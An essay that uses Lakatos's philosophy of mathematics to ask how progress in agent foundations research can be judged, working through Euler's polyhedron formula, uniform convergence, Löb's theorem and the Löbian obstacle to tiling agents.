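# Lakatos's philosophy of mathematics as a standard for progress in agent foundations research

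## Agent foundations and the question of progress

Researchers in agent foundations look for mathematical definitions and theorems about reasoning, decision and self-reference in intelligent agents. An agent here is anything that forms beliefs about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a program, or an idealised reasoner that nobody could build. The field grew out of concern about artificial intelligence, as its founders wanted to know what would justify trusting an AI system more capable than its designers. Its results are mostly theorems, and few yield predictions that an experiment could check, so it is hard to tell whether the field is making progress. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, gave one account of how knowledge improves in mathematics and another of how it improves in empirical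 science, but agent foundations does not fit neatly under either.

### What the research looks like

The name "agent foundations" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that published a technical agenda in December 2014. According to a later update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI retitled the agenda in 2016 to distinguish it from a second one about machine-learning systems. The agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), starts from the claim that testing alone cannot justify confidence in a system that will meet situations and find strategies its designers never imagined. Confidence also requires understanding exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve and why this particular system should be expected to solve it. Work on the first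 kind of understanding can begin now, but the second has to wait until the system exists.

Soares and Fallenstein draw an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player in terms of a tree of possible moves and a procedure for working backwards through it. No machine can search the whole tree, but Shannon's description specified the ideal that practical chess programs approximate. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar description for intelligence in general.

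Most topics in the agenda lead to a short "technical problem", which asks a question in words and requires a formal object as the answer. One of these asks what prediction problem an agent faces when it is part of the world it predicts. The model of a good answer is Ray Solomonoff's 1964 treatment of an easier case, in which the predictor stands outside the world, sees one bit at a time and guesses the next. Solomonoff specified which worlds are possible (any that a program can generate), how to weigh them in advance (simpler ones count for more) and how to score the predictor (by its accuracy on the next observation). Soares and Fallenstein had no answers to these three questions for an agent inside its world.

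Researchers in the field tend to begin with a puzzle about agents, list the properties a solution ought to have (called desiderata), propose a definition, and then try to prove that something satisfies the definition and has those properties. The attempt can fail at any stage. For example, Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a desirable way of assigning initial probabilities to mathematical statements, and in 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can even approximate it. The list of desiderata is itself something of a guess. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that it was unclear which properties one should want in such an assignment of probabilities, and which are achievable.

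Alex Altair (2023), in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, describes a similar routine and adds a check against examples. One concept he wants to define is optimisation, roughly the steering of a system into a small region of its possible states. His test cases include biological evolution, a ball rolling down a hill, and a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, and a good definition should make clear whether each counts as optimisation. He runs no experiments. In a later essay, *Agent foundations* (2025), he places the work somewhere between mathematics and science, though some of his readers dispute that anything lies between the two.

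MIRI housed most of this research for about a decade. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team. Several of its members have since regrouped at Resolution, a nonprofit that does both theoretical and experimental work on AI alignment and invests heavily in automating it. Jeremy Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, names Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni as his colleagues there. He lists tiling agents, reflective oracles, logical induction and infra-Bayesianism among the products of the tradition they mean to continue. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning associated with Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a separate research team. ALTER (2026), the Israeli nonprofit that pays her salary, reports that her team has funding until about the end of 2027.

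### Three cases

Tiling agents, reflective oracles and logical induction each answer to a puzzle that one can state without mathematics.

An agent that builds a more capable successor cannot check in advance everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be more capable. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, most obviously that the successor reasons much as it does and that the agent's own reasoning is sound. But if an agent that reasons by formal proof relies on these grounds, its reasoning becomes inconsistent.

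Two agents that try to predict each other run into a different problem. Each prediction depends on the other, and either agent can make a prediction about itself false by doing the opposite. A reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that both agents can consult about each other, avoids this contradiction by answering at random in certain borderline cases.

A reasoner can also be unsure about mathematics itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a complex machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly how the machine is built and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because they haven't had time to work it out. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, since it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its hypotheses. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements and revising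 them over time.

### Some notions from logic

All of this work relies on a few ideas from logic and the theory of computation. A *formal theory* consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, all specified precisely enough for a program to recognise them. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms describe the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A *proof* in a theory is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. A theory proves a sentence if some proof in the theory ends with it. A program can check any proof line by line, but finding a proof is much harder, and no program can determine, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether one exists.

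A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language. A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness guarantees consistency, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. One can therefore add the axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction, and the result is a consistent theory with a false axiom. The problem of trusting successors arises because a theory can be sound but unable to prove that it is.

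A *Turing machine* is Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer: a finite table of instructions for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. Turing machines can compute anything an ordinary program can. Turing also found questions that no such machine can answer in general, the best known being whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. An *oracle* is an imaginary attachment that answers a chosen class of questions in a single step, including questions no program can answer. Mathematicians use oracles to study what would follow if those answers were available. But an oracle for the stopping question cannot answer that question for machines equipped with that oracle. This is a problem for agents that must predict one another, since each would need an oracle that covers machines with the same oracle.

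### Lakatos on research programmes

Lakatos published his work on mathematics as four articles in 1963 and 1964, and it appeared after his death as the book *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). Written as a classroom dialogue, it argues that mathematicians sharpen their concepts by attempting proofs and finding counterexamples. After the articles, he turned to empirical science and, in a 1970 essay, proposed the standard of progress for which he is better known.

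The essay revises Karl Popper's view that a theory is scientific if some possible observation would refute it, and that scientists should give it up when that observation is made. Lakatos replied that good scientists don't abandon theories this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts that astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newtonian mechanics could not explain, but kept using Newtonian mechanics until Einstein offered a better theory. Lakatos thought they were right to do so. In his view, the unit to appraise is a research programme, a series of theories that share a protected core and a plan for developing it.

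The *hard core* of Newton's programme is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. On their own, these laws imply nothing about what anyone will see in the night sky. Predicting that also takes a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses about, for example, the masses and positions of the planets or the refraction of light in the atmosphere. When a prediction fails, the scientist keeps the core and changes the belt, perhaps by supposing that an unknown planet is pulling on a known one. The *positive heuristic* is a partly worked-out plan for making these changes and building the next version. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed point-like sun. He then let both bodies move round their common centre of gravity, added more planets, replaced the points with balls, set the balls spinning, and let the planets attract one another. He made the first change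 because his own third law ruled out a fixed sun, and observation did not prompt the other early changes either. Lakatos concluded that when the positive heuristic is clear enough, a programme's difficulties are mathematical rather than empirical.

Progress still has to be empirical. The 1970 essay, excerpted online as *Science as Successful Prediction*, defines progress for a series of theories T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Each theory changes its predecessor to deal with some anomaly and keeps its predecessor's unrefuted content.

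- The series is *theoretically progressive* if each new theory predicts some novel fact, one that earlier knowledge made improbable or even ruled out.
- It is *empirically progressive* if observation also confirms some of these predictions.
- It is *progressive* if it is both, and *degenerating* if it is not.

Logical analysis is enough to check for theoretical progress. Empirical progress may take indefinitely long to show, and Lakatos asked for it only occasionally.

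Lakatos's favourite example is Halley's comet. When Newton published his theory, many people took comets for warnings from an angry God, and Kepler had a little-known theory that they moved in straight lines. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet seen in 1682 would return around the end of 1758. It did, after both men had died. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos embellished the story by saying that Halley calculated the time to the minute, but his argument doesn't depend on that detail. Nobody without Newton's theory had reason to expect the comet, and it might not have appeared. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxists, who had predicted that the working class would grow absolutely poorer and, when living standards rose, devised a theory of imperialism to explain why. In a degenerating programme, he said, people construct theories only to accommodate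 known facts.

### The difficulty

One reader of Altair's agenda worried, "how would we know if we were making real progress?" Lakatos's 1970 standard does not answer that question.

Lakatos's 1970 standard for progress is best read as not applying to a body of pure definitions and theorems, which is then neither progressive nor degenerating. The standard is about theories with empirical content, which scientists adjust to cope with awkward observations, and pure definitions and theorems have no empirical content to increase or lose. Taken literally, the standard would make agent foundations degenerating, because Lakatos calls a series of theories degenerating whenever it is not progressive, and a series that predicts no new facts is not progressive. But number theory would then be degenerating too, and Lakatos, who wrote *Proofs and Refutations*, can hardly have meant that.

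This is a lenient view of agent foundations, and Lakatos was not always so lenient with similar work. In 1968 he criticised the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's long attempt to build a logic of confirmation, which did not aim to predict observations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he complained that Carnap set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories and ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. A programme degenerates in this way when its members solve only problems that they created while working on the original one. This charge does not depend on prediction, and it is easy to imagine someone bringing it against agent foundations.

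The field's youth is not much of a defence either. Lakatos did ask for leniency towards new programmes, which may need decades to develop, but he meant to give them time to achieve empirical success. Altair thinks theories in agent foundations could make predictions. Until they do, any case for progress has to rest on the theorems.

Suppose researchers announce that a good method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements should have a certain property, and some years later one of them defines a method and proves that it has the property. This looks like a success, because the requirement was public beforehand and nobody knew whether anything could satisfy it. Sawin and Demski proved that some attractive requirements cannot be met by any program. But the theorem also looks like a fit to known data, because whoever wrote the definition knew the requirement and could discard drafts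 until one met it. Lakatos remarked that Newton earns no credit for the fact that stones fall when dropped, and an astronomer who adjusted a theory until it yielded a comet already in the records would not earn much more.

Both descriptions are accurate, and the comparison with Halley gives no reason to prefer one. After Halley made his prediction, the comet could still have failed to return. With a theorem, the risk comes earlier, while nobody knows whether a proof exists. Even after a correct proof, the definition may satisfy every stated requirement and still miss what it was meant to capture. This leaves open whether a new theorem that satisfies requirements stated in advance counts as progress when nobody has made an empirical prediction. The answer may depend partly on what the definition implies beyond the properties built into it. Lakatos's earlier work may also help answer the question,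 because it describes mathematicians improving their concepts without predicting observations.

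## Lakatos's method of proofs and refutations

Lakatos's main example is the polyhedron, a solid with flat faces such as a cube or a pyramid. A cube has 8 vertices (corners), 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that the same sum comes to 2 for prisms, pyramids and the other solids he tried. The conjecture is that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. In the first of his four articles, *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), Lakatos retells the attempts to prove it as an argument between a teacher and his pupils. The pupils take positions that mathematicians held, mostly in the nineteenth century, and the footnotes give the actual history.

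### Cauchy's proof

The teacher begins with a proof based on one that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1811. It is easiest to follow on the cube.

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The cube becomes a flat network with 8 vertices, 12 edges and 5 faces, and the sum is now 1 because one face has gone.
2. Draw diagonals until every face of the network is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and turns one face into two, so the sum stays the same. The cube needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
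3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and a vertex. Neither changes the sum. At the end a single triangle remains, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

If the sum is 1 at the end, it was 1 after the flattening and 2 for the original solid.

Each step relies on an assumption, or lemma. The *flattening lemma* is that any polyhedron will lie flat once a face is removed. The *splitting lemma* is that every new diagonal produces a new face. The *removal lemma* is that triangles disappear in only the two ways described. According to Lakatos, Cauchy and many other excellent mathematicians never questioned these assumptions. The pupils question them, and the teacher cheerfully admits that he isn't sure of any. He uses "proof" to mean a thought experiment that breaks a conjecture into smaller conjectures, which people can attack separately.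 Such a proof can be useful even if the conjecture is false.

### Counterexamples

One pupil takes a triangle out of the middle of the cube's flat network. This removes a face but no edge or vertex, so the removal lemma is false. The cube still satisfies Euler's formula. Lakatos calls this a *local* counterexample because it refutes a step of the proof, and he calls a counterexample to the conjecture itself *global*.

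The teacher repairs the lemma by removing only triangles on the boundary. The pupil then finds an order of removal in which the eighth triangle is the only link between the last two. Removing it takes away two edges and no vertex, which changes the sum. The teacher's first attempt at a new lemma is trivially true, since it says that if one removes the triangles without changing the sum, the sum does not change. He then claims only that some order of removal leaves the sum unchanged. This is correct, and The Geometry Junkyard, an online collection of geometry, includes an argument by induction that a removable boundary triangle is always available.

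Global counterexamples are more serious because they refute the conjecture itself. Simon Lhuilier thought of the hollow cube, a cube with a smaller cubic cavity inside, after seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's mineral collection. He also described the picture frame, a rectangular frame with diagonal joints at the corners. Two other global counterexamples are the crested cube, which is a large cube with a smaller cube on the middle of one face, and the cylinder, which has a top, a bottom and a curved side, with two circular edges and no vertices.

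| Object | V − E + F | Broken lemma | Type of counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, with a triangle removed from the middle of its network | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 for the cube itself | Removal | Local only |
| Hollow cube | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | Flattening | Local and global |
| Picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Flattening | Local and global |
| Crested cube | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | Splitting | Local and global |
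| Cylinder | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | None of those stated | Global only |

In *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, Bağçe and Başkent (2009) identify which lemma each counterexample in the dialogue breaks. Removing a face from one of the hollow cube's two surfaces leaves the other surface closed, so the cube can't be flattened. The picture frame can't be flattened either, because of its tunnel. On the crested cube, the face under the small cube is a square ring, and a line from its inner boundary to its outer boundary does not divide it.

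The splitting lemma holds for the cylinder, but only because the cylinder's faces have no vertices and so no diagonals can be drawn on them. The proof therefore stops before it reaches a network of triangles, even though none of its stated lemmas is false. It relies on an unstated assumption, which Lakatos calls a *hidden lemma*.

### Five ways to respond

The simplest response to a counterexample is *surrender*. A pupil called Gamma argues that one counterexample refutes a conjecture as well as ten would, so the class should abandon it and try something else. The teacher replies that Columbus did not reach India but found something interesting. Surrender does not explain why the formula works for so many solids.

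Delta, another pupil, prefers to exclude the counterexamples. He says that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is really two polyhedra, one inside the other. A classmate, Alpha, then offers two triangular pyramids joined along an edge, which form a single surface and give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta adds a rule that exactly two polygons must meet at each edge. To exclude the picture frame, he adds that through any point in space there must be a plane that cuts the polyhedron in just one polygon. No such plane exists for points inside the frame's tunnel. Lakatos calls this *monster-barring* and draws on real examples of it. Ernest de Jonquières proposed the rule about planes in 1890 for the same purpose, although it also excludes some dented solids that have no tunnel. Alpha asks why Delta doesn't just define a polyhedron as something for which V − E + F = 2. Richard Baltzer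 had suggested more or less that in 1860. His definition would make the conjecture true by definition, so nobody could learn anything about solids from it.

*Monster-adjustment* keeps the awkward object but describes it differently. Johannes Kepler's "urchin", a spiky solid whose 12 faces are intersecting five-pointed stars, gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. A pupil says that the faces are really the triangles on the outside of the spikes, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. His classmates object that these triangles lie five to a plane, as the points of a star would. The hollow cube can be adjusted similarly by counting it as two cubes, which give 2 each.

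*Exception-barring* accepts the counterexamples and restricts the conjecture to solids that seem safe. One version limits the formula to polyhedra with no cavities, tunnels or "multiple structure" (such as pyramids joined at an edge), but the crested cube has none of these and still gives 3. A more cautious version limits it to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The formula holds for them, but it also holds for many dented solids that this version needlessly excludes. Neither version uses Cauchy's proof.

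*Lemma-incorporation* uses the proof to improve the theorem. The hollow cube and the picture frame break the flattening lemma, so that lemma becomes a condition of the theorem. Lakatos calls a polyhedron *simple* if it can be flattened after a face is removed. The crested cube breaks the splitting lemma, which adds the condition that every diagonal must cut its face in two. The improved theorem is that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron that meets this condition. The cylinder then leads the class to state a hidden lemma, and a later version of the theorem adds that edges must end in vertices. The cylinder fails this condition, but adding a line down its side, with a vertex at each end, makes the sum 2 − 3 + 3 = 2.

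*Proofs and Refutations* reduces the method to four stages. Mathematicians make a conjecture, then find a rough proof that breaks it into lemmas. Then global counterexamples appear, which contradict the conjecture itself. Mathematicians re-examine the proof, find the "guilty lemma", and build it into the conjecture as a condition. The condition often introduces a new concept, which Lakatos calls *proof-generated*. For example, the class in the book's dialogue defines simple polyhedra as those that can be flattened after a face is removed. It chose that definition because Cauchy's proof needs the flattening, not because it matched anyone's earlier idea of a polyhedron.

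### Uniform convergence

Lakatos's other detailed example had more influence on mathematics. A function is continuous, roughly speaking, if its graph has no jumps. In a textbook of 1821, Cauchy stated that if a series of continuous functions adds up to a definite value at every point, then the total is also a continuous function. But Joseph Fourier's 1807 memoir on heat already contained the series

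sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − ¼ sin 4x + …

Each term is a smooth wave, and the total is a sloping line that drops suddenly at regular intervals and starts again. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out in 1826 that such series were exceptions to Cauchy's theorem. He then confined himself to power series (sums of multiples of 1, x, x² and so on), for which he could prove the result. Lakatos counts this as exception-barring, and Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, remarks that the restriction leaves out many functions for which the theorem holds.

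Philipp Ludwig von Seidel went back to Cauchy's argument in 1847 and found the gap. Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, sets out the analysis in modern terms. Let sₙ(x) be the sum of the first n terms at the point x, and let f(x) be the total. To show that f is continuous at x, one has to show that f(y) is as close as anyone likes to f(x) whenever y is close enough to x. The starting point is the inequality

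|f(y) − f(x)| ≤ |f(y) − sₙ(y)| + |sₙ(y) − sₙ(x)| + |sₙ(x) − f(x)|.

The left side is below a small number ε if each of the three terms on the right is below ε/3. The term |sₙ(x) − f(x)| is small once n is large, because the series converges at x. For any such n, |sₙ(y) − sₙ(x)| is small when y is near x, because sₙ is continuous. The difficulty is with |f(y) − sₙ(y)|, which also becomes small as n grows, but how large n has to be may depend on y. The argument needs a single n that works for every y near x.

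nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem* gives a simpler case in which no such n exists. Consider the functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x between 0 and 1. At any x below 1 they shrink towards 0, but at x = 1 they are always 1, so their limit has a jump. To come within 0.1 of the limit, n has to be at least 22 when x = 0.9 and at least 230 when x = 0.99. No value of n is large enough for every x below 1.

Cauchy's argument works if the series converges *uniformly*, which means that for each ε, one n is large enough for all points at once, and so is every larger n. Fourier's series converges at every point but not uniformly, because it converges more and more slowly towards each jump. Finding this hidden condition in Cauchy's proof gave mathematicians a concept they could use elsewhere, for example to justify integrating a series of continuous functions one term at a time. Lakatos credited Seidel with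 discovering both the concept and the method of analysing proofs.

### How a theorem can gain content

Adding conditions to a theorem makes it safer but narrows what it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a cube with a square hole drilled through it. The cube has a tunnel and two ring-shaped faces, so it violates both conditions that came from Cauchy's proof, but it still satisfies V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The improved theorem does not cover this solid, and its proof does not explain why the answer is 2.

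One remedy is to look for a deeper proof, one that covers more of the cases where the result is true. Cauchy's proof is deeper than one that works only for convex solids, because many dented solids can also be flattened once a face is removed. The pupils in Lakatos's dialogue eventually demand a proof whose conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so that it would account for every solid with V − E + F = 2.

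The other remedy is to ask what V − E + F equals in general, rather than requiring it to be 2. Currie describes this as a separate part of Lakatos's method. Mathematicians take an object that is a counterexample to both the conjecture and a lemma, work out which property it lacks, and look for a more general formula, which may add a quantity that is zero in the original cases.

In the dialogue, a pupil reaches this result by gluing polyhedra together. Two ordinary polyhedra have a combined sum of 4. If he glues them along a face, the two faces that meet disappear, and equal numbers of edges and vertices merge, so the sum for the new solid is 2. If he glues them in two places, so that they form a ring, four faces disappear and the sum is 0. Every further tunnel lowers the sum by 2.

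Ring-shaped faces have the opposite effect. To make one, erase an edge that has the same face on both sides. The number of edges falls by one and nothing else changes, so the sum rises by 1. For a solid without cavities that has h tunnels and r edges erased in this way, the result is

V − E + F = 2 − 2h + r.

The picture frame has one tunnel and no ring-shaped faces, which gives 0, and the crested cube has one ring-shaped face and no tunnel, which gives 3. The drilled cube has one tunnel and two ring-shaped faces, which gives 2 − 2 + 2 = 2, so it satisfies Euler's original formula only because the effects of the tunnel and the ring-shaped faces cancel. The hollow cube has an outer and an inner surface that each contribute 2, which gives 4. The urchin also fits if its faces are counted as stars, since its value is then −6, the value for a surface with four tunnels. The better theorem therefore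 covers, as ordinary cases, objects that Delta wanted to exclude by definition.

### A test for revised definitions

Lakatos did not write a checklist, but his examples suggest three questions to ask when someone revises a definition or a theorem.

- **Did the proof locate the restriction?** Someone who adds a condition should be able to point to the step of the proof that fails without it. Seidel could do this. Abel chose power series because he could prove the result for them, and not because he had found the faulty step in Cauchy's argument.
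- **Does the new condition explain the counterexample?** It should identify something about the object other than the fact that the theorem is false of it. One can see that the picture frame won't lie flat without counting anything. On Baltzer's definition, the only thing wrong with the frame is that its sum isn't 2.
- **Did the content grow?** The revised result should cover cases or answer questions that the best earlier result did not. The theorem about simple polyhedra covers more than the theorem about convex ones, and the formula with tunnels covers more still.

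Lemma-incorporation alone is usually enough for a yes to the questions about the proof and the counterexample. Whether the content grew is a separate question that takes some judgement. Currie points out that people can stretch a concept forever. Someone could call continuous functions polyhedra, invent faces and edges for them, and work out their sums. That would cover more cases, but it would be silly. Currie's best criterion is that worthwhile stretching leads to interesting new conjectures, which he admits is hardly a satisfactory answer.

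None of the three questions involves observation, so they can apply to work in agent foundations as long as there is a proof to examine and a flaw in an earlier definition or theorem.

### Objections

The logician Feferman agreed with much of Lakatos's analysis but thought it left out logic. Lakatos shows proofs improving but never says what makes one proof better than another. Feferman answers that mathematicians have informal criteria for an adequate proof, that logic can explain these criteria, and that improvement means moving from inadequate proofs to adequate ones. He adds that guessing ends once somebody has an adequate proof, although later mathematicians may generalise the result or see it differently.

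Lakatos's own example supports him to some extent. Cauchy's argument confuses "for every point there is an n" with "there is one n that works for every point", and logical notation makes the difference plain. But progress requires more than logical adequacy. Euler's formula follows from Baltzer's definition by a valid one-line proof. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer Seidel's theorem to this result, but the questions about explanation and content do.

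Corfield (2002) argues in *Argumentation and the Mathematical Process* that Lakatos's method accounts only for changes to a concept's definition and misses more fundamental developments. He also thinks Lakatos was wrong to treat creative work as finished once axioms are in place. Mathematicians who agree on the axioms, and on which proofs are correct, still argue about whether a definition has the right level of generality or how to extend it.

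The history of Euler's formula supports Corfield's point. Around 1639 René Descartes wrote down two facts about solids that together imply the formula, but he didn't combine them. According to Lakatos, Descartes was still thinking in terms of angles and faces. Euler had to introduce the concept of an edge, and a new word for it, before anyone could state the conjecture. The method of proofs and refutations does not account for that step. Feferman gives other examples of advances that were not responses to counterexamples, including imaginary numbers, points at infinity in geometry, and the unifying concepts of group theory and linear algebra.

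This objection seems correct, and it limits the three-question test. The test can compare a revised definition with the one it replaces, but it is much less useful for judging the first definition of a concept, and agent foundations has many first definitions.

The last objection is historical. Lakatos worked through only two cases in detail, and critics say that no other theorem developed the way Euler's did. Brendan Larvor, in *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?*, reports this charge without settling it, but he finds that refutations are rare in mathematics generally and almost non-existent in twentieth-century mathematics. Feferman asks how mathematics progressed before 1847 if Seidel discovered the method only in that year.

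The uniform convergence example is also weaker than it looks. According to nLab, Cauchy denied that Fourier's series refuted his theorem. He argued in 1853 that a closely related series fails to converge at x = 1/n, a point that moves as one adds terms. If "converges everywhere" includes moving points like this, it amounts to uniform convergence, and Cauchy's theorem was true all along. Lakatos later came to hold a similar view.

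Records of ordinary mathematical work would be better evidence than a third famous case. Pease and Martin (2012) analysed one such record in *Seventy four minutes of mathematics*. It came from the third Mini-Polymath project, in which volunteers worked together online on a mathematics competition problem. A single competition problem is still a small sample, and people do not usually invent new concepts when solving one.

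Larvor offers a partial defence. Lakatos moved from counterexamples that contradict a theorem to what he called *heuristic* counterexamples, which are consistent with the theorem but expose a weakness, such as a lack of generality. The drilled cube is a heuristic counterexample to the theorem about simple polyhedra. Such counterexamples can prompt mathematicians to improve a theorem that nobody has refuted.

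The historical objection matters most if the method is meant to describe how mathematics has usually developed, because that claim needs far more evidence than Lakatos gave. Currie thinks he relied too much on history and should have defended his rules on their merits. If the method is instead a standard for judging revisions, it mainly needs good reasons for its verdicts. Whatever Cauchy meant in 1821, uniform convergence is a better response to Fourier's series than a retreat to power series, because it identifies the step that fails and covers more functions.

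## The obstacle to self-trust from Löb's theorem

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff drafted a paper about agents that build other agents. They found that an agent that reasons by proof cannot in general approve a successor that reasons in the same theory. They called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle because it comes from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic.

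### Löb's theorem

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem uses a sentence that means, roughly, "I am not provable". Peano Arithmetic cannot prove this sentence, so the sentence is true. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that means "I am provable". Such a sentence could be provable and true, or unprovable and false, and nothing obvious settles which. Martin Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that it is provable. His first draft dealt only with Henkin's question, but a referee suggested a more general formulation:

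*If a theory proves "if P is provable, then P", then it already proves P.*

"Provable" here means provable in that same theory, which must contain enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs.

Suppose P is a statement about whole numbers that nobody has proved or refuted. Most mathematicians would accept that if Peano Arithmetic proves P, then P is true. Accepting this conditional expresses confidence in Peano Arithmetic, not a view about whether P is true. But Peano Arithmetic can prove the conditional only if it can prove P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the case where it can prove P trivial, because a theory that proves P can easily prove that any statement implies P. For example, a strengthened version of Frank Ramsey's theorem about colouring finite sets is true, but Peano Arithmetic cannot prove it, and therefore cannot prove "if this theorem is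 provable, then it is true" either.

Now let P be the false sentence 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that 0 = 1 is not provable, that is, that the theory is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The proof

Write □P for "the theory proves P". The proof relies on three conditions, which logicians call the Löb conditions:

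- (a) If the theory proves P, then it also proves □P. The theory is strong enough to check its own proofs.
- (b) The theory proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q. In other words, it can prove that it draws ordinary inferences.
- (c) The theory proves □P → □□P. This is condition (a) again, but now the theory itself proves it.

Gödel's methods also give a sentence L that the theory proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose the theory proves □P → P.

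1. The theory proves L → (□L → P), since that is half of the equivalence. By (a) and (b), it also proves □L → (□□L → □P).
2. By (c), it proves □L → □□L. Together with step 1, this gives □L → □P.
3. The theory proves □P → P by assumption, so it proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so the theory has proved L.
5. By (a), it then proves □L. From □L and □L → P it concludes P.

Löb's paper includes a version in ordinary language. For any sentence A, let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If B is true, then so is A. This conditional is B itself, so B is true, and therefore A is true. Since A could be anything, every sentence is true. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because □ means "provable" rather than "true", and step 3 works only for sentences P for which the theory proves □P → P.

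### Assumptions about provability

The Löb conditions are a good example of what Lakatos called a proof-generated concept. According to *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016), Gödel sketched the proof of his second theorem but never published the details he had promised. Hilbert and Bernays wrote the proof out in 1939 and listed conditions on provability to organise a long argument. Löb later simplified the conditions. *The Absorption Law, or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb* (2018) calls his version a superior analysis of the proof. Textbooks such as *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) now include conditions of this kind in the statement of Löb's theorem, a step Lakatos called lemma-incorporation.

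Counterexamples show that the conditions matter. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi, 2019) describes one by Andrzej Mostowski, in which a sentence counts as provable if it has a proof that is not a proof of 0 ≠ 0. If the theory is consistent, exactly the same sentences are provable as before. But the theory can now prove that 0 ≠ 0 is not provable, which looks like a proof of its own consistency. Mostowski's definition satisfies (a) and (c) but not (b). Feferman found a definition that satisfies (a) and (b) but not (c).

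Mostowski's definition would not help an agent that wanted to trust its own reasoning. It excludes proofs of 0 = 1 by stipulation, much as Baltzer excluded unwelcome polyhedra, but such a proof would still make the agent's reasoning inconsistent.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to model an AI system that modifies itself. According to Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they refined the work at two MIRI workshops, the first with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. A "tiling" agent would approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Under the more general definition in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time.

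The agent in the 2013 model has a goal and reasons in a theory T, which we can take to be Peano Arithmetic plus some axioms about the agent's surroundings. It takes an action only when it has proved in T that the action achieves the goal. It doesn't compare better and worse outcomes. It can also build another agent, but only when it has proved in T that doing so achieves the goal.

Suppose the successor has the same goal, theory and rule as its parent, but a faster computer. Since the parent can't predict what the successor will do, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required the parent to base its trust on abstract reasoning about the successor's properties. They called this requirement the Vingean principle.

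Write G(b) for "action b achieves the goal". The parent would have to reason as follows.

1. To build the successor, the parent must prove in T that if the successor takes any action b, then G(b).
2. The parent knows the successor's design, so it can prove that the successor takes b only if T proves G(b). In symbols, if the successor takes b, then □G(b).
3. To get from □G(b) to G(b), the parent needs the conditional □G(b) → G(b), which means that T is right about b if it proves G(b).
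4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this conditional only if it already proves G(b).
5. So this argument works only if T proves, for every action the successor might take, that the action achieves the goal. The parent would have to check those actions individually, and the point of trusting the successor was to avoid that.

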